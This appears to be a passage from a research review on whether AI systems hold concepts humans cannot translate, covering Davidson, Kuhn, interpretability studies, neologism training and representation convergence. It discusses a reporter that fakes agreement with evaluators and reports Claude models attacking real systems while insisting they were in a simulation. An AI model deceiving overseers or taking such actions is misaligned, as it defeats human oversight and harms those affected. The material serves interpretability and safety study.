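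On the other version, a scheme fits experience, by which Davidson meant all possible evidence, past and future. He argued that a theory that fits all of it is simply true. An alien scheme would then be one that is largely true but untranslatable. We could apply this test only if we understood truth independently of translation, and Davidson thought we don't. The logician Alfred Tarski required a theory of truth for a language to yield, for every sentence in it, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white". The second half translates the German sentence, so we couldn't write any such statement for a language we couldn't translate.

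This last step is less convincing for a predictor than for a speaker. A predictor forecasts frames of video, which people can compare with what the camera later shows. They can therefore establish that its internal states carry information about the vault before translating any of them. Davidson could answer that tree rings carry information about rainfall without trees having concepts. But if a network's categories aren't concepts in Davidson's sense, his argument doesn't apply to them, so it gives an evaluator no assurance that anyone can translate them.

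### Charity and partial failure

Ketches and yawls are two-masted sailing boats that differ in where the smaller mast stands. Suppose a ketch sails by and your companion calls it a "yawl". Your companion may have misjudged where the mast stands, or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. If your companion has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. You then work out what your companion means by "yawl" by assuming that they believe the mast is where you see it.

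An interpreter of an unknown language starts out knowing only which sentences the speakers accept. Davidson argued that the interpreter can't begin without assuming a great deal about the speakers' beliefs, and that the only workable assumption is that they generally agree with the interpreter's own. Under this principle of charity, the interpreter matches each sentence to conditions that the interpreter believes hold when speakers accept it, making exceptions for errors that are easy to explain. Davidson considered charity unavoidable because, until the interpreter has matched up the sentences, there are no beliefs to call mistaken.

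Suppose that speakers reject a sentence whose most natural translation is something we firmly accept. We could say that they have a different concept, or keep the translation and say that they have a different opinion. Davidson held that no general principle or evidence forces the choice. Either description becomes clearer as the shared background grows, so we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts. Davidson did not conclude that everybody shares one scheme, because if we can't make sense of schemes being different, we can't make sense of their being the same either.

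Davidson's argument allows for smaller gaps, which are the mismatches most likely to trouble an evaluator. He granted that a language may have a simple predicate that matches no predicate in another language, and that we can describe such a gap clearly because both languages refer to the same objects. The model that sorts eight objects by colour alone is one example, since the evaluator can point to the objects and show where the two sortings differ. A system that lacked a counterpart to "safe" but shared most other categories with people would be another.

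### Kuhn's clashing taxonomies

Davidson's targets included Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science. Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend had borrowed the word "incommensurable" from mathematics, where it describes lengths with no common measure, such as the side of a square and its diagonal. Kuhn (1983) recalls in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability* that both claimed that, after some changes of theory, the words of one theory are not enough to define every term in the other.

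Kuhn's claim that scientific theories can be incommensurable became narrower over time. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, shows that in 1962 the claim also covered differences in scientists' standards and in what they observe, and that Kuhn also wrote of scientists working in different worlds. By the 1980s it concerned only small clusters of terms that depend on one another. Kuhn later said that the claim had only ever been about some meanings of some words. Sankey finds this far from obvious in the original book, while McDowell (2025) argues that the thesis was local all along. Either way, Davidson's argument against total failure of translation doesn't apply to the later version.

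That version is about terms for kinds of things. Kuhn (1990), in *The Road Since Structure*, proposes that two kinds may not overlap unless one contains the other. For example, nothing is both a dog and a cat. When naturalists met the platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young, they had to redesign part of the classification rather than just add a label. Translation fails when a translator would have to add a kind that overlaps an existing one.

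For example, Ptolemy's astronomy counted the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn as planets. Copernicus removed the Moon and the Sun from the list and added Earth. The two categories overlap but neither contains the other, so Kuhn holds that a follower of Ptolemy had no way to express "planets travel around the sun".

A follower of Ptolemy could still define the new kind as the old planets minus the Sun and Moon, plus the Earth. This list classifies every known body correctly, but it gives no way to classify newly discovered ones, such as the four moons of Jupiter that Galileo saw in 1610. A translation that only lists cases has the same defect when an evaluator uses it to judge a new type of plan.

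Phlogiston is Kuhn's best-known case. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that burning things give off phlogiston, a "principle" that made them combustible, and that air can absorb only so much of it. Joseph Priestley found a gas in which candles burned fiercely and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air with so little phlogiston that it could absorb a lot. Antoine Lavoisier called the gas oxygen. A translator can replace "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" in a report about Priestley's jar, but elsewhere the phrase fits ordinary air with extra oxygen, and "phlogiston" itself corresponds to nothing in modern chemistry. If the translator chooses a suitable modern phrase each time, many of the sentences are true, but readers can no longer see why Priestley thought they belonged together. Phlogiston was supposed to explain both why charcoal burns and why metals resemble one another,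 and no single thing in the translation explains both.

The two chemists could still test their theories against each other by lowering a candle into the same jar. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* argues more generally that theories whose terms differ in meaning remain comparable where those terms refer to the same things. An evaluator who shares observables with a machine has at least this basis for comparison.

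### Learning without translating

Davidson joked that Kuhn was brilliant at describing pre-revolutionary science in our post-revolutionary idiom, which suggests that the old science can be translated. Kuhn replies in *Dubbing and Redubbing* that a historian who explains an old theory is teaching a language. Anyone can learn to use "phlogiston" and "principle" as Priestley did, but someone who has learned two languages may still be unable to translate between them. Kuhn thought that Quine had overlooked this, and that most of Quine's arguments that many translations are possible equally support the conclusion that there is often none.

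A defender of Davidson could answer that once English speakers have learned to use "phlogiston", the word is part of English and the translation is easy. Kuhn accepts that people can add old terms to their vocabulary, but holds that they must keep those terms separate from the rest. Before the 1780s, chemists classed substances partly by whether they were solid, liquid or gas, so liquidity was essential to water. Modern chemists count ice and steam as water too. A person can master both uses of "water" but must always remember which one applies.

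For an evaluator, much of this dispute is about what to call the result. Kuhn conceded that a speaker of one language can, with enough effort and imagination, understand anything said in another, and that understanding is most of what an evaluator needs. But he was talking about human languages, which have teachers who can show learners examples. It doesn't follow that people could learn whatever categories a network uses.

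In Kuhn's account of how people learn scientific terms, two groups can agree in all ordinary cases and still differ in a way that matters only when something unexpected happens. Physics students learn "mass" and "weight" together with Newton's laws. Some learn what mass is from the law that force equals mass times acceleration, and then meet the law of gravity as a discovery about the world. Others could learn it from the law of gravity and then discover the law of acceleration. Both groups would apply the words to the same things and agree on every law. But if astronomers then found the Moon straying from its predicted path, the first group would be free to revise the law of gravity, while the second would feel bound to keep it.

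### Nagel's objection

The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected, in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), that arguments like Davidson's make reality depend on what people are able to think. Some people have a permanent mental age of nine and can never learn general relativity. Suppose everyone were like that. General relativity would still be true, though nobody could state it. If one of these people suggested that the world had features none of them could conceive, they would be right, and a philosopher among them who called the suggestion meaningless would be wrong. Nagel saw no reason to think our own position is different. In his view, our general idea of existence lets us say that there may be things beyond our concepts, even though we have no idea of any particular one.

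The objection succeeds against any inference from "we could never recognise it" to "it could not exist", but it is weaker against Davidson's claim about what we could have grounds to believe. People with a mental age of nine could follow most of what physicists say about lunch and the weather, which would give them good reason to think the physicists' other remarks meant something too. This is a partial failure of translation against a common background, and it runs in only one direction, because the physicists understand everything the others say. Davidson mentioned such asymmetries only to set them aside. They are the most relevant case for AI, since a system trained on human writing may handle human categories perfectly well and also have others.

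### Alien concepts

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines alien concepts as those that a machine uses and that remain effectively untranslatable for people. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal causes. Other machine concepts that people don't understand are merely unfamiliar, and people could grasp them with effort or a good explanation, as some chess grandmasters have done with concepts from a chess program.

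Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that general intelligences built from neural networks have few or no alien concepts that are vital to their behaviour. They call a broader version the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, people can understand everything that matters to the behaviour of any intelligence within some class of explanatory complexity, given enough time, memory aids and concise explanations. In its weak form, they can understand most of what matters. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that they offer no arguments that the principle is true, and that nobody has yet defined the classes of complexity. They state it because they believe interpretability research can't succeed without something like it. That makes the principle important, but it isn't evidence that the principle is true.

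The principle draws on an analogy with computers. Any universal computer can simulate any other, so perhaps any sufficiently general mind can understand any other. But simulating a process is much easier than understanding it. A clerk with enough paper and time could carry out every multiplication in a large neural network and still have no idea why it gave its answer.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts as both untranslatable and incomprehensible, but Kuhn's work gives a reason to distinguish the two, because people may be able to learn a concept that they can't translate. The weak principle could also be true and still not be enough for an evaluator. If people understood why a system acted as it did in 999 runs out of 1,000, they would understand most of its behaviour, but the remaining run might be the one in which it disabled the camera.

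### More properties than descriptions

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Xeno-Interpretability* that a language model may represent and use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. They compare the idea with Nagel's earlier argument that we could know every objective fact about a bat and still be unable to imagine its experience, though their own claim is about representation, not experience.

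Part of their case is a proof about infinite sets. Let Z be the set of internal states that a network could be in at some point in its computation. A property is any subset of Z, such as the states in which the network represents Paris. A description is a finite string of symbols, in English, mathematics or computer code. We can put all such strings in a single list, d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, by taking the shortest first. If Z is infinite, we can also pick out an endless series of different states z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Now define a property P by the rule

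zₙ has P exactly when zₙ lacks the property that dₙ describes.

If dₙ describes nothing, let zₙ have P. P differs from the first described property at z₁, from the second at z₂, and so on, so none of the listed strings describes P. This is Georg Cantor's argument that a set always has more subsets than members. The rule for P does describe it, but only in a richer language in which we can state what every string in the first one describes, and that richer language also leaves some properties undescribed.

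Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so Z is finite. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the strict gap then disappears, since anyone could in principle describe a property by listing the states that have it. But the list can be too long to write. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, so for eight states a person could write out all 256. A layer of 300 neurons that are each on or off has 2³⁰⁰ states, and specifying a typical property of those states would take about 2³⁰⁰ bits, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

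This proof doesn't show that a network uses a property that people can't describe. It also applies to a mercury thermometer. If the height of the mercury varies continuously, there are more sets of heights than there are descriptions, but the thermometer contains nothing alien. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most subsets of Z are arbitrary cuts or noise. They count an internal structure as a representation only if it reliably tracks some regularity and plays a reproducible part in the network's computation. They leave open, as an empirical question, whether any such structure lies beyond human concepts.

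One can go further than they do, because they accept computer code as a form of description and a network is a finite file of code and weights. That file is a finite description, of a sort, of every distinction the network uses, but it may be far too long for anyone to understand. This is the "messy" mismatch that Christiano and colleagues feared, and the theory of infinite sets is irrelevant to it.

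### Locating a representation without interpreting it

The more useful part of *Xeno-Interpretability* is its distinction between locating a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have located a representation when they can say where in the network it occurs, detect when it is active, and alter it with consistent effects. They have interpreted it when they can say what it is about. They could locate a representation without being able to interpret it, much as astronomers can catalogue a radio source before anyone knows what it is.

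Pierucci and colleagues would therefore search for structures that recur across many inputs, that change the network's behaviour when researchers intervene on them, and for which researchers find only weak or shifting explanations. They imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes a program's result. "An expectation that turns out wrong" roughly describes all of these, but the network might be using something more exact. The last criterion is hard to apply with confidence, since a feature may lack a good explanation either because it is alien or because nobody has yet thought of the right one. They concede that a feature with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary meaning.

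The record of successful interpretation is weak evidence against xeno-representations, because researchers usually choose what to look for. Probes need labels, and many other methods begin with a trait or contrast that a researcher chose. Suppose a network uses 1,000 distinctions and researchers build probes for 200 human concepts, of which 150 work. All 150 successful probes will be for human concepts, whether or not the other 850 distinctions are familiar. Sparse autoencoders avoid part of this bias because they start from the network's own activity, but researchers commonly judge the results by whether people can label them. Xeno-representations would be among the results that people can't label, along with noise and the method's own mistakes.

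### Whether charity would hide a mismatch

Suppose an interpreter applies Davidson's method to a reporter in the SmartVault. The reporter says "The diamond is on the pedestal" whenever the video looks right. The interpreter sees the same video, believes on the same occasions that the diamond is there, and concludes that this is what the sentence means. If the reporter is a human simulator, a perfectly faked video won't reveal this, because it also deceives the interpreter and the two still agree. The principle of charity favours interpretations on which speaker and interpreter agree, so here it hides the mismatch between their concepts.

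Davidson's method draws on many sentences, and an interpreter who walked into the vault and found a photograph would have to revise their interpretation. But that correction would come from the visit rather than from charity, which guarantees agreement only on most matters, no matter which. A system could agree with people on 9,990 of 10,000 questions and differ on the ten about whether a strange new plan is safe.

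Agreement is also weaker evidence of shared concepts when training has produced it. Davidson's interpreter assumes that a stranger is mostly right because there is no other way to begin interpreting. Developers reward a reporter for giving the answers they would give, so it will tend to agree with them whatever categories it uses internally.

Pierucci and colleagues describe a case in which testers told several of Anthropic's Claude models that they were working in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error let the models reach real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite substantial evidence that it wasn't, and making this clearer did not reliably stop its attacks. The model may have been mistaken, or "simulation" may have had some other role in its reasoning, such as marking an action as permitted.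 Its words alone do not settle which, and Davidson thought no evidence could force a choice between a false belief and a different concept. However, Anthropic could also examine the model's internal activity, and found weak evidence that the models' statements were sometimes more confident than their internal state, or inconsistent with it. Pierucci and colleagues do not treat the case as an example of an alien concept, but it suggests that researchers can sometimes use evidence that is unavailable to someone interpreting speech alone.

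It is harder to say what would count against Davidson. We would need good reason to call a system's states or signals beliefs or statements before translating them, and most of them would have to resist every attempt at translation. A network that wrote fluent English but contained a few hundred features nobody could name would not be a counterexample, because Davidson allowed local gaps against a shared background.

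Agents trained to cooperate come closest to having untranslatable concepts. In one experiment that Pierucci and colleagues cite, such agents developed signals that gave them near-perfect scores but were hard for people to interpret. The scores are evidence that the signals inform the receiver, which partly answers Davidson's question about how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. But the experimenters had set the task, so they knew roughly what the signals had to convey. In a more serious case, one agent would survey a site, a second would put its message into another code, and a third would use the result to build a working machine that no person could have designed, while people failed for years to translate either message.

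Davidson's defenders could still deny that the messages were language. People can already deny that sperm whale calls are language, though the calls have a complex structure that varies with context and researchers don't know what most of them are for. If the defenders would deny it whatever the agents achieved, then "every language is translatable" is true only because of how they use the word "language", and an evaluator can't infer from it that anyone will be able to translate a machine's categories.

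## The view that people can learn a machine's concepts

If a machine uses a concept that no human word expresses, people could try to learn it without translating it, as Kuhn thought historians learn "phlogiston". Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) recommend this in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat understanding and controlling AI as a problem of communication between the two.

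They illustrate the premise with a diagram of two overlapping circles. H contains the concepts people have and M those machines have. The overlap, M∩H, contains shared concepts, H−M those only people have, and M−H those only machines have. Some human concepts clearly have counterparts in machines. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and its internal representations. The usual example from M−H is the 37th move AlphaGo played in its second game of Go against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised commentators, and according to Hewitt and colleagues nobody yet understands the general idea behind it.

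The diagram is simplified, because a machine's concept may match a human one in most cases and differ in the rest. Researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, to remind people that the machine's category probably differs from theirs in ways nobody has worked out yet.

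### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts in M−H (those the machine has and people lack) and tried to teach them to people. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task. They assumed that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its internal activity, so their method would miss concepts stored in another form.

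AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For a given position, Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and several that it rated lower. They recorded the network's activity at each step t, writing zₜ⁺ for the preferred line and zₜ⁻ for a worse one. They then looked for a list of weights v that would

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step.

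The product v · z scores how strongly the concept is present, and the inequality requires the preferred line to score at least as high as the alternative. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the sizes of the weights, pushes most of them to zero. For example, if one neuron is always more active along the preferred line, v can pick out that neuron and ignore the rest. An all-zero v satisfies every inequality, so a further condition has to exclude it. For plans that prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. To favour advanced ideas, they used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move.

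Many of the resulting candidates were familiar or useless, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first tested whether another AI could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. In the cases they present, these students improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

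The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activity on positions from human games. In one late layer, the activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector v more accurately from the AlphaZero directions than from the human ones. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 175 of every 10,000 passed both filters.

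A "novel" concept here is one that is more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games. A grandmaster might know an idea but seldom play it, so a concept that passes this filter may not have been new to people.

### Teaching four grandmasters

The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), names the participants as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first attempted the puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

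| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the natural move is to put a bishop on e3. AlphaZero first puts it on g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepares to advance a pawn that shelters its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before being taught and two of four afterwards.

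Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what these puzzles have in common. The grandmaster may have learned a concept that nobody can yet put into words, or a much looser lesson, such as to take strange moves more seriously. Schut and colleagues think the second possibility is less likely with elite players, who already look for surprising moves. A control group of grandmasters who spent the same time studying random AlphaZero puzzles could have tested this, but the study didn't include one. It did include a control group for the AI students, trained on random positions.

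The sample is also very small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but their counts imply a larger error. Eight scores rose and two fell, all by whole puzzles, for a net gain of 11, so the standard error must be at least 0.32. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least eight of the ten changes would be rises about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the study, which Schut and colleagues call only a proof of concept, can't show that learning these particular concepts caused it.

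Matching AlphaZero's move is also an imperfect measure of understanding. According to the preprint, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but chose another, which counted as a failure. A match can overstate understanding too. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before any teaching but missed an important follow-up, then got a later puzzle for the same concept wrong.

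Other studies have compared machine teaching with unaided learning, with mixed results. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which people could not reliably infer a concept from examples alone, but could apply a symbolic definition that a machine had learned. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), participants trained on electrical circuits and then tried to transfer a learning strategy to two related domains. Some taught themselves, some received explanations generated with a language model, and some received short explanations by experts. The machine-generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach the strategy.

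### Training a new word

For language models, Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing new words, or neologisms, either to give a machine a human concept or to name one of the machine's own. A language model first converts each word into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Researchers add a new word w with its own embedding, E_w, and use it in ordinary requests. Each request x comes with a chosen response y_c, which shows the concept, and a rejected response y_r, which doesn't. Training then looks for the embedding that minimises the average loss:

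min over E_w of the average of L(x, y_c, y_r).

The loss L falls as the model comes to favour the chosen response over the rejected one. All the model's other weights stay fixed, so it behaves as before whenever the word is absent. The new word therefore has to draw on abilities the model already has.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Google's Gemma model. They replaced "ensure" with a new word in requests such as "Ensure that the response is between 600 and 1000 words". Gemma never met the length limits with "ensure", but met them much more often with the new word. They trained another word to make responses more varied, and tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Gemma normally guesses 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses it had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number, while random guessing would have a 69% chance after ten. The new word made the guesses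 much more varied.

They also trained a word for Gemma's own notion of a good answer. Gemma wrote and scored several answers to each question, and the researchers used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen response and the lowest-scoring as the rejected one. When they used the new word to ask for "extremely" good answers, Gemma gave the results an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good answers. The test compares the word only with its negation, so it doesn't show that using the word improved on Gemma's ordinary answers.

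A request for an extremely good tiramisu recipe produced effusive prose, while the negated request produced a refusal to provide unsafe recipes. Such contrasts give people clues about what Gemma rates highly. But Hewitt and colleagues did not test whether people who read these responses could predict Gemma's scores, so they named a machine's concept without showing that a person had learned it.

### Whether models can explain their new words

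People can sometimes learn what a word means to a model by asking it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained seven new words in a small Gemma model, each for a behaviour such as giving short answers, flattery or wrong answers. On average, the words closed 92% of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. Although training had included no definitions, Gemma could often describe what a word did. To check a description, the researchers put it into a request in place of the word and measured whether the same behaviour followed. Long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average, but Gemma's first synonym closed only 25%.

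Some synonyms that a model gave for a trained word looked strange but still worked. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms. For example, when asked about a word trained to produce single-sentence answers, Gemma described it as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. An evaluator who dismissed "lack" as nonsense would have missed its effect on both models.

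The 83% figure probably overstates how well Gemma explained itself. A stronger model wrote the long descriptions by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. For a word that made Gemma say "like" all the time, the researchers suspect that the stronger model detected this pattern in the answers. A description can also produce the right behaviour without giving the right meaning. The description for "wrong answers" closed 127% of the gap by asking for random words, strings of characters and misspellings, which score well as wrong answers but aren't what "wrong" means.

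Using a word on request is also different from recognising what it refers to. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026), words trained only through requests of the form "Give me a … answer" failed tests of recognising and comparing examples in 11 of 12 cases. With training on direct questions instead, such as whether a given answer contained the concept, 17 of 18 training runs passed.

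Even then, the models could not always explain the words. Africa and Holmes taught three larger models a word for reckless advice about extreme sports, and the models could recognise and compare examples with at least 93% accuracy. When they were asked what the word meant, Qwen's most common answer was "imbalance", though it occasionally gave "risky" or "careless". Gemma's answers were "understand" or "lied", and OLMo's were "entity" or "object". A poor explanation is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, and an evaluator may learn more from the model's judgements of examples than from its definitions.

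### Scale and ordinary language

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues answer several rival views, including the view that larger models will come to share human concepts anyway, since models have already acquired so many. They reply that some oddities will probably persist, such as a meaningless word in a request that drastically changes the response, and that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap between human and machine concepts.

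The second part of this reply confuses ability with concepts. A calculator multiplies better than any person without having a new concept of multiplication, and Schut and colleagues themselves list raw computing power as one possible source of superhuman play. But the rival view has a similar weakness. A model could acquire every human concept, leaving H−M empty, and also add concepts of its own, enlarging M−H. Neither argument can replace a direct comparison of what networks and people represent.

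Another view is that existing words are enough, because a long description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues grant that this may be possible, but compare it to having to describe a house every time you mention one. Without the word, you also couldn't form new combinations such as "houseboat". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't establish their title's claim that we can't understand AI without them. An evaluator checking one dangerous plan could use a long description if it was accurate.

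The experiments so far give little support to the stronger claim. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, compared new words in the Mistral 7B model with the plain English instructions they had used to generate the training examples. For short answers, the new word closed 95.5% of the gap and the instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. The seven concepts in the Gemma study also began as English instructions, such as "Be as concise as possible". Experiments that start from a working description can't show that ordinary language is inadequate.

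In a harder case, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define this property but have no simple way to recognise it. The researchers trained the word alongside others for short answers and for answers with many numbers. With the new word, Gemma produced a suitable answer 67% of the time, compared with 28% when given five examples instead. The new words also did better when the researchers asked for all three properties at once. This is better evidence that a new word can convey something hard to describe, but the learner was again a model. The learner is also a model in *Skill Neologisms* (2026), which proposes new words as a way for models to acquire skills they can combine.

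### Concepts that people may be unable to learn

Hewitt and colleagues say that a useful new word must refer to something just beyond the learner's understanding. Schut and colleagues chose elite players partly for this reason, and kept only concepts that another AI could learn. This was a sensible way to look for teachable concepts, but it can't show how many are unteachable, just as probes for human concepts can't show how many other distinctions a network uses.

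The 97.6% of candidates that failed the first filter don't provide an estimate either. Some were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues report the figure together with their rule for choosing a student, so many candidates may have failed before anyone tried to teach them, because no earlier version of AlphaZero was ignorant enough. The student was also a poor stand-in for a person, since an earlier AlphaZero might learn from positions that would teach a grandmaster nothing, or fail where a grandmaster would succeed with a short hint.

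To estimate what share of a machine's concepts people can't learn, researchers would need to select concepts that measurably affect its behaviour, whether or not they seem teachable, then try to teach them to people and compare the results with a control group. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* suggests that the strongest test of teaching is whether people can solve problems they couldn't solve before. Failure would still be hard to interpret, because better teaching might have worked. Schut and colleagues gave the grandmasters a fixed amount of time, and suggest letting future participants try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it rejects them. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that language models should teach people, to help them keep up with potentially superhuman concepts.

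Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because people and AlphaZero share the rules and the goal. Grandmasters who learn to recognise an unfamiliar pattern know that its purpose is to help win the game. People could learn to use one of the SmartVault predictor's categories through imitative generalisation and still not know whether it had anything to do with the diamond.

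## Whether networks share one set of internal concepts

If the world favours certain concepts, as the theory of natural latents suggests, then networks that differ in design and training should represent the world in much the same way. Researchers can test this by comparing networks with each other, without knowing what any network's categories mean.

### Measuring similarity

A network represents each input as a list of numbers. Two networks' lists may differ in length, and the fifth number in one has no particular connection with the fifth in the other. Researchers therefore give both networks the same inputs and check whether inputs with similar lists in one network also have similar lists in the other.

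| | Cat | Lion | Car | Truck | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

One measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input i, researchers find the set N(i) of the k other inputs that a network places closest to it, and count how many of these the two networks share:

overlap = average over i of |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k.

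With k = 1, both networks pair the cat with the lion, the car with the truck and the oak with the pine, so the overlap is 1. Unrelated networks would average 1/5.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall geometry instead. For each network, researchers make a table K of the similarity between every two inputs, and shift it so that each row and column averages zero. They then compute

CKA = (sum of KᴬᵢⱼKᴮᵢⱼ over all i and j) / (‖Kᴬ‖ ‖Kᴮ‖),

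where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the tables are proportional. For the two networks above it is only 0.25, because A puts the vehicles between the animals and the trees, while B puts the animals in the middle.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Images and text are like the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks increasingly recover the reality behind them.

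Huh and colleagues reasoned that every task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for many tasks than for a few, and that larger networks are more likely to be able to form the best one. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that performed well on a wide range of tasks had more similar representations than those that performed badly. They then compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images.

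Agreement was low, however. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement for one pair of models on 1,024 images and captions and found an overlap of 0.135 at k = 10. On average, the two models shared 1.35 of each item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 by chance. The 2024 evidence for convergence therefore mostly showed that agreement was increasing.

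Huh and colleagues acknowledged that convergence could be limited because different sensors may capture different information. Touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the theory supporting convergence assumes sensors that match events to observations one to one. It also argues that a statistical model of reality is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge on it.

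### Whether overall geometry converges

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why larger networks might look more alike without being so. First, when a network represents each input with thousands of numbers and researchers test only about a thousand inputs, even unrelated representations have a CKA well above zero. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score is likely to be higher by chance.

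To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, found the highest score again, and repeated this many times. If s is the real score and c is a threshold that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c. They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between CKA and a language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but found little evidence of convergence on overall geometry, or even on the distances between near neighbours.

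In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues pointed out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. So they added a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, they found the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, and counted the links that two trees share. The trees for the six things above have five links each and share three: cat–lion, car–truck and oak–pine.

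All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, and the overlap generally rose with the models' capability. You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight of

exp(−|log(dᴬ/dᴮ)| / τ),

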